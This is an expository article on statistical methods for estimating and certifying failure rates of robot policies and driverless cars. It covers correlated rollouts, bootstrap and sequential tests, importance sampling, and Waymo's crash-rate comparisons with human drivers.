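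Retraining can also change the correlation. In the shadowed-table example, if all scenarios of the same kind are equally hard, ρ is about 0.42 for the original policy and about 0.01 for the retrained one, whose failures are less concentrated in the shadow. The same 3,000 rollouts would be equivalent to roughly 630 independent trials for the original policy and 2,780 for the retrained one.

The simplest remedy in simulation is to draw a new scenario for every rollout. Repeating a scenario is still useful for finding out whether the policy fails on it consistently or only occasionally. On a real arm, it may also save the work of rearranging the table.

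Developers who use repeats can compute an interval with a grouped bootstrap. They draw scenarios at random from the test results, keeping all rollouts of a scenario together and allowing the same scenario to come up more than once, and then recalculate the failure rate. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) applied the method to 2,000 starting scenes from LIBERO, with three runs in each scene. A difference of 0.47 percentage points between two policies had an interval of 0.12 to 0.82. Drawing whole tasks instead of scenes widened the interval to 0.07 to 0.98, as expected if the difference varied from task to task.

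The bootstrap is less reliable when there are few groups. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a test of policies under changes to the robot's hardware setup, resamples whole tasks in this way and warns that with only ten tasks, its intervals may not cover the true value as often as intended. The bootstrap is also useless when a test has no failures, because every resample contains only successes and the interval again has zero width.

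### Stopping early

The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the developer chose the number of rollouts in advance. GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding rollouts only while certification still looks feasible, but this changes the error rate. Suppose a tester follows their table of minimum sample sizes and checks the results after 45, 77, 105 and 132 rollouts. The tester certifies the policy as soon as a check shows at most zero, one, two or three failures, respectively. If the policy fails exactly 5% of the time, each check alone has at most a 10% chance of passing it, but the chance that it passes at least one of the four is about 20%.

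A crude fix is to divide the error allowance among the planned checks. With four checks at 2.5% each, the first would need 72 rollouts without a failure instead of 45.

Other methods allow a check after every trial. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe one for deciding whether a new policy is better than an old one. The tester runs both policies and gives each a progress score between 0 and 1. An evidence value starts at 1, and after each pair of runs the tester multiplies it by

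1 + ξ(new score − old score),

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen using only earlier results. If the new policy is no better, the evidence value is not expected to grow. A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and is not expected to grow has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore stop as soon as it does and declare the new policy better. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight pairs in a row in which only the new policy succeeds would be enough, since 1.5^8 is about 26.

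Snyder and colleagues tried the method on more than 4,500 rollouts on real robots and 2,000 in simulation. It needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests of a fixed size, and up to 50% fewer than the best sequential tests that record only success or failure. Gao and colleagues cite a saving of up to 32% for a sequential test that records only success or failure. These savings are best cases, and distinguishing nearly equal policies still takes many trials.

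Part of the saving comes from partial credit. If two policies never finish a task, but one completes 90% of it and the other never moves, both have a success rate of zero but very different progress scores. But a policy can make more progress on average and still fail more often, so a developer who wants to claim fewer failures should score each run as 0 or 1. The method also gives no upper bound on either policy's failure rate. Getting one requires a separate test of fixed size or a sequential method designed for bounds.

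### Evaluation seeds and training seeds

In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six publicly released policies three times each with different evaluation seeds. On the LIBERO tasks that vary the object, two policies scored 100.00% with a standard deviation of 0.00. All three runs used the same 500 starting states, so these scores do not establish that the policies would always succeed from other states. The researchers warn that their error bars describe how much results vary when the same test is repeated, and that they are not confidence intervals for other scenarios and do not include variation between training runs.

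If those 500 starting states were a random sample of the ones a user would meet in the same ten tasks, zero failures would give an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate in those tasks, but no bound for any other task.

Whether training seeds matter depends on the claim. A buyer who will install one particular network needs only that network's failure rate. But a claim that adversarial retraining reduces failures is about the method, so variation between seeds matters. Testing one retrained policy 10,000 times measures that policy very precisely but shows almost nothing about how the next retraining would turn out. GS and colleagues trained each of their policies with a single seed, so their certificates apply to those policies and can't be used to rank the training algorithms.

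Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, examined the evidence for 12 trained policies, some released by others and some they had trained themselves. None had complete results from three independent training seeds. Two of the policies, built on different vision-language networks, succeeded in 84.12% and 83.78% of 10,000 rollouts each. Ma and colleagues say more training seeds are needed to confirm this difference.

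Training with three seeds is better than training with one, but it still leaves a wide range for a method's average success rate. HIVE-Bench reported success rates for one vision component under three training seeds, and they average 29.9%. A standard small-sample calculation gives a 95% interval of about 25% to 35% for the method's average, which is much wider than a reader might expect from the number of rollouts.

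Reports can easily separate variation across training runs from the uncertainty due to a limited number of rollouts. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) states that its plus-or-minus figures describe how a difference varies across three training seeds, not the uncertainty of any one model's success rate. It also identifies which comparisons rest on a single training run. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) reports that its own policy scored 96.9% on LIBERO's long tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points across three training runs, and gives a separate confidence interval to account for the limited number of rollouts. Developers of retrained policies could use the same format.

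### What robot papers report

Most papers have reported much less. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 well-known papers on real-robot policies from 2023 to 2025. These papers usually ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave confidence intervals or compared policies with paired tests. One typical design used five objects with three trials each. Even if all 15 trials succeeded, the failure rate could be as high as 18%.

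Arkhangelskiy's counter-example is a 2025 Toyota Research Institute study of large behavior models, which are single networks trained on many manipulation tasks. The researchers ran 50 trials per condition on real robots and 200 in simulation. They alternated between policies in the same session, and the people running the robots did not know which policy was in control. They reported the uncertainty of each success rate and corrected their tests for the number of comparisons.

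Such precautions can matter more than extra trials. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, one policy's completion rate differed by 22 percentage points depending on whether the camera and a bin were on the same side of the setup or on opposite sides. If the setup changed like this between tests of the original policy and the retrained one, a developer could easily mistake the difference for an effect of retraining.

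Fifty trials are still too few to detect small differences reliably. Arkhangelskiy calculates that measuring one policy's success rate to within five percentage points takes about 380 trials, and that detecting a five-point difference between two policies takes 600 to 1,500 pairs of trials. Gao and colleagues give 356 trials per policy as the number needed to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

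Arkhangelskiy proposes comparing how long successful picks take as well as how many picks fail. With 25 to 30 rollouts per object, this separated two pairs of policies that success rates alone could not separate. The method is a sensible way to rank policies when robot time is scarce, but it doesn't help a developer who needs a low bound on dropped items, because that bound depends on the number of drops and the number of trials.

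Simulated benchmarks have plenty of rollouts but share some of these problems. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) audited benchmarks including LIBERO for shortcuts, statistically insignificant differences, and gradual overfitting to the test. A model that could not read the instructions did relatively well on LIBERO. Gao and colleagues discuss a similar audit in their survey. They report that such a model, with only 90 million parameters, came close to the best published results, and that many reported gains on LIBERO were not significant. With 2,000 independent rollouts per policy, a difference between 97% and 98% success is barely detectable. The six policies' average scores in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* lie within 1.58 points of each other.

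*NS-VLA* (2026) uses one-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals where a policy never succeeded, and tests two policies on the same 1,200 scenarios. Running both policies on the same scenarios is especially useful after retraining, because the developer can look only at those where the old and new policies had different outcomes. In one comparison in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement*, the new policy succeeded in 19 scenarios where the old one failed, and failed in eight where the old one succeeded. If each of the 27 had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would have occurred 5.2% of the time. This suggests that the new policy is better, but reporting only the 19 new successes would make the evidence look conclusive.

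### Averages that hide clustered or severe failures

Researchers who prefer worst-case results object that a low average failure rate can hide a condition in which the robot nearly always fails. The rate can also give a dropped sponge the same weight as an injured hand.

Both problems occur in practice. Ma and colleagues retrained a policy that succeeded in 91% of rollouts across 50 simulated tasks. When it had to hang up a mug, it succeeded only 36 times in 100 in ordinary scenes and 34 times in 100 in randomised ones. Chance can't explain two results this low, even for one task picked out of 50. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* found that another policy averaged 75% success over six kinds of change, but succeeded in 95% of scenarios with altered lighting and only 38% of those with changes to the robot itself.

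Failures can differ just as widely in severity. In tests by GS and colleagues, a policy for a simulated four-legged robot failed its task in only 1.5% of rollouts but exceeded its safety budget in 99.8%. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, the operator had to stop one policy for safety in 18.6% of episodes and another in 2.0%, although the second had a problem with dropped items.

Those who favour sampling reply that a developer should report failure rates by condition and by severity alongside the average. For the shadowed table, the developer would report one rate for shadowed picks and one for all others, with separate rates for missed picks, drops and collisions. This answers much of the objection if the developer chooses the groups before seeing the results. Otherwise the developer can easily merge a bad condition with a good one.

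Bounding the failure rate separately for each condition takes more rollouts. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 rollouts without a failure for one condition. Ten conditions take 590, or 1,040 if all ten bounds must hold together with 95% confidence. Rare conditions need deliberate sampling. If 2% of picks are in shadow, 3,000 random picks would include only about 60 shadowed ones, and even if all 60 succeeded, the upper bound on their failure rate would be 4.9%. The developer can instead run 1,000 extra shadowed picks to measure that rate precisely, and still weight it at only 2% in the overall average.

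Reporting a separate failure rate for each listed condition doesn't help with conditions nobody thought to list. If shadows aren't on the list, the average hides failures that occur in shadow, whereas an adversarial search might find them.

Ordinary sampling also cannot establish very low rates for severe failures. After 3,000 independent rollouts without a collision, the bound is 0.1%, which allows one collision a day for an arm making 1,000 picks a day. To show that collisions happen in fewer than one pick in a million, a developer would need about three million rollouts without a collision. These would take a real arm 104 years at the pace of Cowling's ball-picking tests, about 79 rollouts a day.

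## Turning adversarial search into a failure rate

Specialists in rare-event simulation argue that developers can use the same search to find failures and estimate how often they occur. If the search draws scenarios at random with known probabilities, the developer can correct for the oversampling of hard scenarios and estimate the failure rate under the stated distribution. This correction is called importance sampling, and analysts have long used it for rare events in finance, insurance and queueing.

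### Weighting each failure

Let p(s) be the probability of scenario s under the stated distribution, q(s) its probability under the search, and f(s) the probability that the policy fails in it. The failure rate is

Σ p(s) f(s) = Σ q(s) × [p(s) / q(s)] × f(s), summed over all scenarios.

The right-hand side multiplies and divides each term by q(s), which makes it an average over scenarios drawn from the search. The developer can therefore run N rollouts in such scenarios, count each failure as its importance weight w = p/q instead of as 1 and each success as 0, and divide the total by N.

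In the invented example of the shadowed table, suppose a search puts half its rollouts in shadow, where only 2% of picks take place, and each policy gets 200 rollouts and fails exactly as often as expected.

| | Shadowed | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the stated distribution, p | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Probability under the search, q | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weight, p/q | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| Original policy's failures in 100 rollouts | 90 | 2 |
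| Retrained policy's failures in 100 rollouts | 20 | 5 |

The estimate is (90 × 0.04 + 2 × 1.96) / 200 = 3.76% for the original policy and (20 × 0.04 + 5 × 1.96) / 200 = 5.3% for the retrained one, and both match the true rates. The unweighted share of failed rollouts falls from 46% to 12.5%, so a developer who used that share would report a large improvement even though the retrained robot drops more balls.

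Weighting removes the distortion, but it doesn't always reduce the number of rollouts needed. The retrained policy fails mostly outside the shadow, where only half of this search's picks fall. The weighted estimate of its failure rate has a standard error (the typical variation between repeated tests) of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 200 random picks. For a third policy that failed in 20% of shadowed picks and never elsewhere, however, 200 weighted rollouts would be as precise as about 5,500 random ones. A search distribution built around the original policy's failures can therefore be a poor choice for testing the retrained policy.

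A common summary of the weights is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², taken over all rollouts, including successes. It equals the number of rollouts when all the weights are equal and is close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest. Here it is 104 out of 200. It would be the same for all three policies, even though their estimates differ greatly in precision, because it depends only on the weights and not on where the failures occurred. It mainly shows how evenly the test covered the stated distribution.

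To let readers check such an estimate, the report should state p and q and confirm that q gives a positive probability to every scenario that p does. Otherwise, the search could never draw some scenarios that p allows, and no weighting could correct for their absence. The report should also give the effective sample size and the largest weights or, preferably, publish the weight and outcome of every rollout.

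Many adversarial searches have no usable proposal distribution q. If an optimiser keeps altering the worst scenario it has found so far, it may be impossible to calculate how likely it was to propose a given scenario. The developer can still build q around the failures found, then hold it fixed and draw new scenarios from it. The attack budget should include the rollouts used to find q.

### Driving simulations

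In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car among five others on two kilometres of a Californian highway. They learned p from recordings of real traffic. Each scenario specified the vehicles' starting positions, directions and speeds, and 404 numbers that controlled the other drivers' behaviour. A rollout counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold.

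O'Kelly and colleagues found the search distribution, q, with the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of scenarios, picks out the most dangerous 1%, moves q towards them, and repeats. In scenarios drawn from the resulting distribution, other vehicles tended to box the car in, and those behind it drove 20% faster. The researchers then fixed q and drew new scenarios from it to estimate the failure rate.

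They report 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling. Compared with driving on real roads, they report a speed-up of 10 to 300 times the number of processors, though much of that comes from a simulator that runs faster than real time. These figures exclude the computation needed to find q. For a car steered mainly by lidar, the search used 100 batches of 5,000 rollouts before the 100,000 that produced the estimate. The variance of the estimate was 2 to 16 times lower than with random sampling, so those 100,000 rollouts were as precise as 200,000 to 1.6 million random ones, but the total including the search was 600,000. The search took a smaller share of the rollouts for a car steered by camera, with 20,000 for the search and 50,000 for the estimate.

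O'Kelly and colleagues also ran random tests, which provide a check on the weighted estimates. The table gives dangerous rollouts per 100,000, with standard errors.

| Car | Time to collision below | Weighted estimate | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 0.14 s | 2.0 ± 0.9 | 1.2 ± 0.3 |
| Lidar | 0.15 s | 6.6 ± 1.5 | 8.1 ± 0.8 |
| Lidar | 0.19 s | 108 ± 10 | 133 ± 3 |
| Lidar | 0.20 s | 164 ± 14 | 186 ± 4 |
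| Camera | 0.22 s | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 4.6 |
| Camera | 0.23 s | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 20.6 ± 6.2 |
| Camera | 0.24 s | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 43.2 ± 9.0 |
| Camera | 0.25 s | 45.2 ± 13.5 | 67.5 ± 11.3 |

The random tests used 1.3 million rollouts for the lidar car and 50,000 for the camera car. Seven of the eight weighted estimates are lower than their random-test counterparts, two of them by about 2.5 standard errors. The rows overlap, since a rollout below 0.14 seconds is also below 0.15, so this is weaker evidence than eight independent comparisons. The pattern could be chance, but it could also appear if the search had undersampled some kinds of dangerous event.

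### When the search misses a way to fail

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that neglecting a failure region can produce an estimate that is far too low but looks precise. In a version of its example adapted to a walking robot, sideways pushes follow a standard normal distribution, with positive values for pushes to the right. The robot falls if the value is above 4 or below −3. The true failure rate is 138 in 100,000, nearly all of it from pushes to the left.

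Now suppose the search has found only the falls to the right, and the developer centres q on a push of 4. Ten thousand weighted rollouts will almost certainly give an estimate close to 3.2 in 100,000, with a 95% interval from about 3.0 to 3.3. The estimate is over 40 times too low, and the interval gives no sign of the error.

This q meets the formal requirement because it gives every push a positive probability. But it draws a leftward push of 3 or more only about once in a trillion rollouts, and such a push would have a weight in the hundreds of millions. The estimate would therefore be far too low in any test that someone will actually run, even though it is correct on average over enough tests.

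The effective sample size computed from the weights of the successful rollouts would typically be only about ten out of 10,000, because the search hardly ever tries the mild pushes that make up most of p. This warns that ordinary scenarios have had little testing. It doesn't show that they contain failures, because the effective sample size would be just as low if the robot never fell to the left and the estimate were correct.

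One remedy is to draw a fixed share of the scenarios from p. With a 20% share, no weight can exceed 1/0.2 = 5. In the example, 2,000 of the 10,000 pushes would come from p, and the chance of at least one fall to the left would be 93%. One such fall would raise the estimate from 3 to about 53 in 100,000, an increase the developer could hardly overlook.

Capping the weights also makes a guaranteed bound possible. The Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply, because weighted failures no longer all count as 1. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived a replacement. At 95% confidence it is

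upper bound = estimate + √(2V ln 40 / N) + 7W ln 40 / [3(N − 1)],

where V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes and W is the largest possible weight. After a test without failures, only the last term remains, and it comes to about 8.6W/N. With W = 5 and 10,000 rollouts, the bound is 0.43%, whereas 10,000 random rollouts without a failure give 0.03%.

The bound is more useful when the search finds many failures with small weights. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a simulated quadrotor with a true failure rate of about 1.37%. Their model of the failure region missed some failures, so they drew only 15% of scenarios from that region and the rest from p. With a million rollouts, the weighted bound was 1.38%, slightly tighter than the ordinary bound of 1.43% despite the imperfect search.

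Another remedy is to combine several search distributions, one around each known way of failing. Arief and colleagues show that such a mixture works efficiently if it covers the most likely failure scenario in every region. However, it is hard to know whether every way of failing has been found. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, warn that importance sampling can miss the less likely kinds of failure and so give a biased estimate.

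Failure rates are harder to estimate in more detailed scenarios because the weights become more uneven with every added dimension. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, addressed this with mixtures of eight simplified distributions. Their mixtures gave the smallest errors in the estimated failure rate across five test problems. One of these was a diving fighter jet with 202 random disturbances, which could fail by hitting the ground or stalling. A robot rollout with a new push or bump at every step has a similar number of dimensions.

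Arief and colleagues try to avoid needing a complete list. They train a classifier to find a region guaranteed to contain every failure, then estimate the probability of that region, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The guarantee assumes that anything more extreme than a failure is also a failure. That is plausible for the strength of a push, but less so for the position of a ball or the angle of a lamp.

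The simplest safeguard is a separate random test. If the robot's failure rate were 3.2 in 100,000, then 3,000 random pushes would produce two or more falls only about 0.4% of the time. At the true rate of 138 in 100,000, the chance is about 92%. A random test of this size would almost certainly miss a failure region with a probability of one in a million, but it would catch the errors that matter most to the overall rate. The test takes little compute in simulation, so a developer who reports a weighted rate has little reason to omit it.

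### A quadruped and a robot arm

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, a 2026 study by researchers at Tsinghua University and the company Dense-AI, applies importance sampling to retrained robot policies. Its corresponding author, Shuo Feng, also published a 2023 paper in *Nature* on dense reinforcement learning for validating the safety of autonomous vehicles.

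The researchers trained a small neural network on earlier rollouts to predict how risky a situation is, and used its risk score in three ways. First, they used the score to direct data collection towards risky scenarios, and trained a specialist policy on the resulting data. Second, a gate switches control to the specialist if the score passes a threshold, and otherwise leaves it with the original policy. Third, they used the score to define q for the evaluation.

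In simulation, a Go2 quadruped had to cross uneven ground. At each step, the test sampled a bump or dip from 10,000 combinations of position, width and height, favouring those with high risk scores. A rollout's weight was the product of p/q over its steps. About 120,000 weighted rollouts per policy gave failure rates of 3.58 in 10,000 for the original policy and 1.47 in 10,000 for the gated system, a 59% reduction.

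The researchers also matched 119,920 pairs of rollouts by random seed. The new system succeeded in 681 pairs where the original had failed, and failed in 335 where the original had succeeded. These counts are unweighted and come from a test with a lot of difficult ground. The net gain of 346 is 29 in 10,000 rollouts, about 14 times the weighted improvement of 2.1 in 10,000. The new system did introduce many failures. How common they would be on ordinary ground depends on their weights, so a report should also give weighted totals for the failures fixed and the failures introduced.

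The paper plots 95% intervals for the quadruped but reports no effective sample size. That omission matters because each rollout's weight is a product of step weights, and these products can become extremely uneven. When sampling was weighted towards risky ground, 1% of choices were still made uniformly at random. This caps the weight of a single step at 100, but two steps could give a rollout a weight of 10,000, and a test rollout could last 30 steps. Drawing a tenth of all rollouts entirely from p would cap the weight of a whole rollout at 10.

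A random test might also have been enough. Running 120,000 random rollouts per policy should produce about 43 failures from the original and 18 from the new one, and would detect a difference of that size about nine times in ten. The case for weighting is much stronger on a real robot arm, where each trial takes a person's time.

For that test, an AgileX Piper arm had to put a banana on a plate. The researchers ran each of three policies 50 times, using the same 50 starting scenes.

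| Policy | Weighted failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.15% | 6.22–16.72% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen scenes | 18.05% | 9.43–28.25% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen scenes, with gate | 8.53% | 4.59–13.12% |
| Specialist | 6.05% | 1.83–11.93% |
| Specialist, with gate | 3.72% | 1.31–6.63% |

The researchers calculated the gated rates without running extra trials. The gate chooses a policy once, from the first camera image, so they could take each outcome from the policy it would have chosen. They computed the intervals by resampling whole trials.

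The effective sample size was 12.44, so the heaviest trial carried at least 8% of the total weight. Weights average 1 in the long run, so a failure in that trial would have added roughly eight percentage points to the estimated rate. The researchers call the estimates imprecise, but the intervals can't reflect the effect of such a failure, for the same reason that resampling is useless after a test without failures.

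The heaviest weights belong to the scenes with the lowest risk scores, which the search drew less often than sampling from p would. The gate left the eight lowest-risk scenes of the 50 to the original policy, so the heaviest trial was one of those eight. Its outcome counts equally towards the original policy's rate and the gated system's rate. The drop from 11.15% to 3.72% is therefore better supported than either rate, since both rates depend heavily on those eight trials to represent all the easy scenes.

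The evidence for smaller differences in the table is even weaker. Adding the gate to the specialist lowered the failure rate by 2.33 points, with an interval from 0 to 6.99. The upper limit is exactly three times the estimate, which is what resampling would produce if the whole gain came from a single trial. The 4.81-point advantage over the gated policy retrained on random scenes has an interval from 0.00 to 9.90.

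The bound from Dietrich and colleagues would be too loose to be useful with so few trials. If the test drew 10% of its scenes from p, as the training collection did, the largest possible weight would be 10, and the last term of the bound alone would exceed 100%.

### One risk model for three jobs

Using the same risk model for training, gating and testing saves work and does not bias the weighted estimate in the long run, but the model's errors can affect all three. Suppose the model wrongly gives low scores to dips in the ground. Then the training data will contain few dips, the original policy will stay in control when the robot reaches one, and the test will rarely include one. The test would therefore be least likely to find the failures that training left unrepaired. A developer can reduce this risk by building q from a separate model trained on other rollouts, and by adding a random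 test.

The researchers trained the arm's risk model on 99 episodes and eight image coordinates. They held out no episodes to check its predictions, so there is little evidence of how well it identifies risky scenes outside its training data.

The gate threshold also needs careful reporting, because changing it can lower the failure rate without retraining. The quadruped's six rounds of training used a threshold of 0.8 and reduced the failure rate from 3.58 to 2.43 in 10,000. The researchers then lowered the threshold to 0.5, so that the specialist took over more often, and the rate fell to 1.47 in 10,000. The threshold change accounted for nearly half of the total improvement.

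They chose the new threshold on validation rollouts whose scenarios or seeds differed from those in the final test, which is the right procedure. If they had tried many thresholds on the test rollouts and kept the best, the reported rate would probably be too low. For the arm, they used 100 scenes from the risk model's training pool to choose a threshold of 0.15. None of these was among the 50 test scenes, but the risk model may separate safe scenes from risky ones better in its training pool than elsewhere. A report should state which data determined the threshold, how many values the developer tried, and the failure rate before and after the change.

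### Raw failure shares in ROBOGATE

A search without weights can still help find the conditions in which a robot starts to fail. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) mapped these conditions for a scripted pick-and-place controller on a simulated Franka arm. The first 10,000 runs evenly covered fixed ranges of eight conditions, including friction, the object's weight and size, and the number of obstacles. Kim then ran another 10,000 in the ranges where the arm had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. Adding the second set improved a model that predicts failure from the conditions. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, rose from 0.754 to 0.780.

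| Runs | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 spread evenly | 6,668 | 66.7% |
| 10,000 near the failure boundary | 3,615 | 36.2% |
| All 20,000 | 10,283 | 51.4% |

None of these shares measures how often the arm would fail in deployment. The controller was the same throughout, and the share fell in the second set because the search left out many conditions in which the arm nearly always failed. The combined figure of 51.4% depends on Kim's decision to make the two sets the same size. On a separate suite of 68 industrial scenarios, a scripted controller for the same arm never failed.

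The 66.7% estimates the failure rate when the values of each listed condition are spread evenly across its range (on a logarithmic scale for friction and weight). Few warehouses have conditions distributed this way. Kim also varied weight and size independently, although larger objects are usually heavier.

Weighting the same runs could give a failure rate for a particular warehouse. The boundary runs aren't enough on their own, because every one included at least one obstacle, so they provide no data on an empty table. The evenly spread runs cover that case, just as including a share of p does in a search distribution. An owner who knows what the arm will handle could write down p, work out q from Kim's two sampling rules, and weight the 20,000 recorded outcomes without running the simulator again. If the warehouse handles mostly light objects that are easy to grip, the rate could be far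 below 51.4%. The effective sample size would show how many of the runs meaningfully affected that rate.

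## Counting failures in real operation, as for autonomous vehicles

A warehouse owner who reweights Kim's simulated picks still has to guess what the arm will meet. Many road-safety specialists distrust such guesses, because real traffic includes situations that nobody thought to list, at their true frequencies, and real cars have dirty sensors and worn tyres that a simulator may leave out. They think a safety claim should rest on the number of failures in real use divided by the amount of use.

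*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of guidelines for comparing driverless cars with human drivers, treats predictions as helpful early in development and less valuable once data from public roads build up. But the developer has to release the system before collecting those data, and rare failures take an enormous amount of use to count.

### How many miles a safety claim takes

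Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated these amounts in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using the 2013 US rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| A death rate no higher than the benchmark, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Its death rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the benchmark | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
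| A death rate below the benchmark, if it is really 20% lower: even chance of success | 5.0 billion | 225 years |
| The same, with an 80% chance of success | 11.3 billion | 518 years |

The first row is the bound for a clean run, with miles in place of rollouts, and equals ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. It is a minimum because it assumes that the cars are never involved in a fatal crash.

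Kalra and Paddock calculated the second row from the fact that a count of x deaths varies by chance by about √x. A 95% interval extends 1.96√x on either side of the count, which is 20% of the count when x is 96. At the benchmark rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles of driving.

Retellings of the third result disagree, probably because the report gives two answers. Let λ₀ be the human death rate and λ the fleet's true rate, 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. The fleet then needs

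n = λ × [(1.645 + z) / (λ₀ − λ)]² miles.

With z = 0, this gives 5.0 billion miles. The fleet's observed rate is about as likely to fall above its true rate as below it, so a test of that length would fail to detect the improvement about half the time. Setting z to 0.842 raises the chance of detecting it to 80% and increases the required distance to 11.3 billion miles. A fleet only 5% better than human drivers would need 215 billion miles.

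Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release. The required test distance falls quickly for more common events, though. Showing a 20% reduction in reported injuries takes 161 million miles.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven further than that, with 271.3 million miles covered by the end of June 2026 with nobody at the wheel. The company publishes a comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers on its own website. Its employees also developed much of the method and wrote the main journal papers behind it, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The comparison covers crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, whoever was at fault. It includes cars that had stopped in the road but not cars in valid parking spaces.

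| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo's page shows its intervals as bars on a chart. The counts and intervals above are calculated from its published reductions, treating the human rate as exact, so they account for chance in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the benchmark. In September 2026 Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, but 841 is the central estimate of injury crashes avoided. Chance variation alone gives a range of about 813 to 867, so "at least" is too strong.

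Waymo builds the benchmark from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. It weights each part of a county by how much Waymo's cars drive there, since dense districts usually have higher crash rates. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the 32% that human drivers are thought not to report. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust for underreporting of serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those two comparisons stricter. It can't match the time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

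Waymo leaves a city out of the comparison until it has enough miles there. Release notes from Waymo (2025) list driving in Atlanta and Mountain View without a human comparison, and Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to the comparison in June. The 271.3 million miles cover five areas (Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta) but not Houston, Dallas and Nashville, where Waymo also carries passengers. Withholding small samples is reasonable, but a company should set the mileage threshold in advance. Otherwise it could withhold a city because the early results were bad.

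Even a city that passes the threshold can have too few miles to judge the rarest outcome. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, where its cars have had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over that distance and would have none about 15% of the time. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate there is 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22.

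### An outside count, and other objections

Since 2021 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Until 2025 the requirement covered scrapes that few human drivers would report. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports up to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash.

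The researchers answered "yes" or "maybe" for 64 of the 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. Over about 50 million miles, this gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 police-reported crashes for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. If the researchers had counted all 372 crashes, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate.

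The study is only partly independent. Its mileage comes from Waymo, and Teoh and Kidd wrote the RAVE checklist with Waymo employees. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies do not publish their driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes these companies by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage but can't show how often crashes happen.

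Waymo's and IIHS's estimates of the human injury-crash rate differ most in San Francisco. Waymo estimates 6.71 crashes per million miles there, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS estimate 1.27. Waymo's figure includes unreported crashes and gives most weight to the streets its cars use. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. The rate for Waymo's own cars, 0.67, is 90% below Waymo's human benchmark and 47% below the IIHS one, so the size of its lead depends heavily on which human driving it is compared with.

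Another objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. The comparison with newer cars largely answers the point about old cars. Waymo has no crash-rate comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

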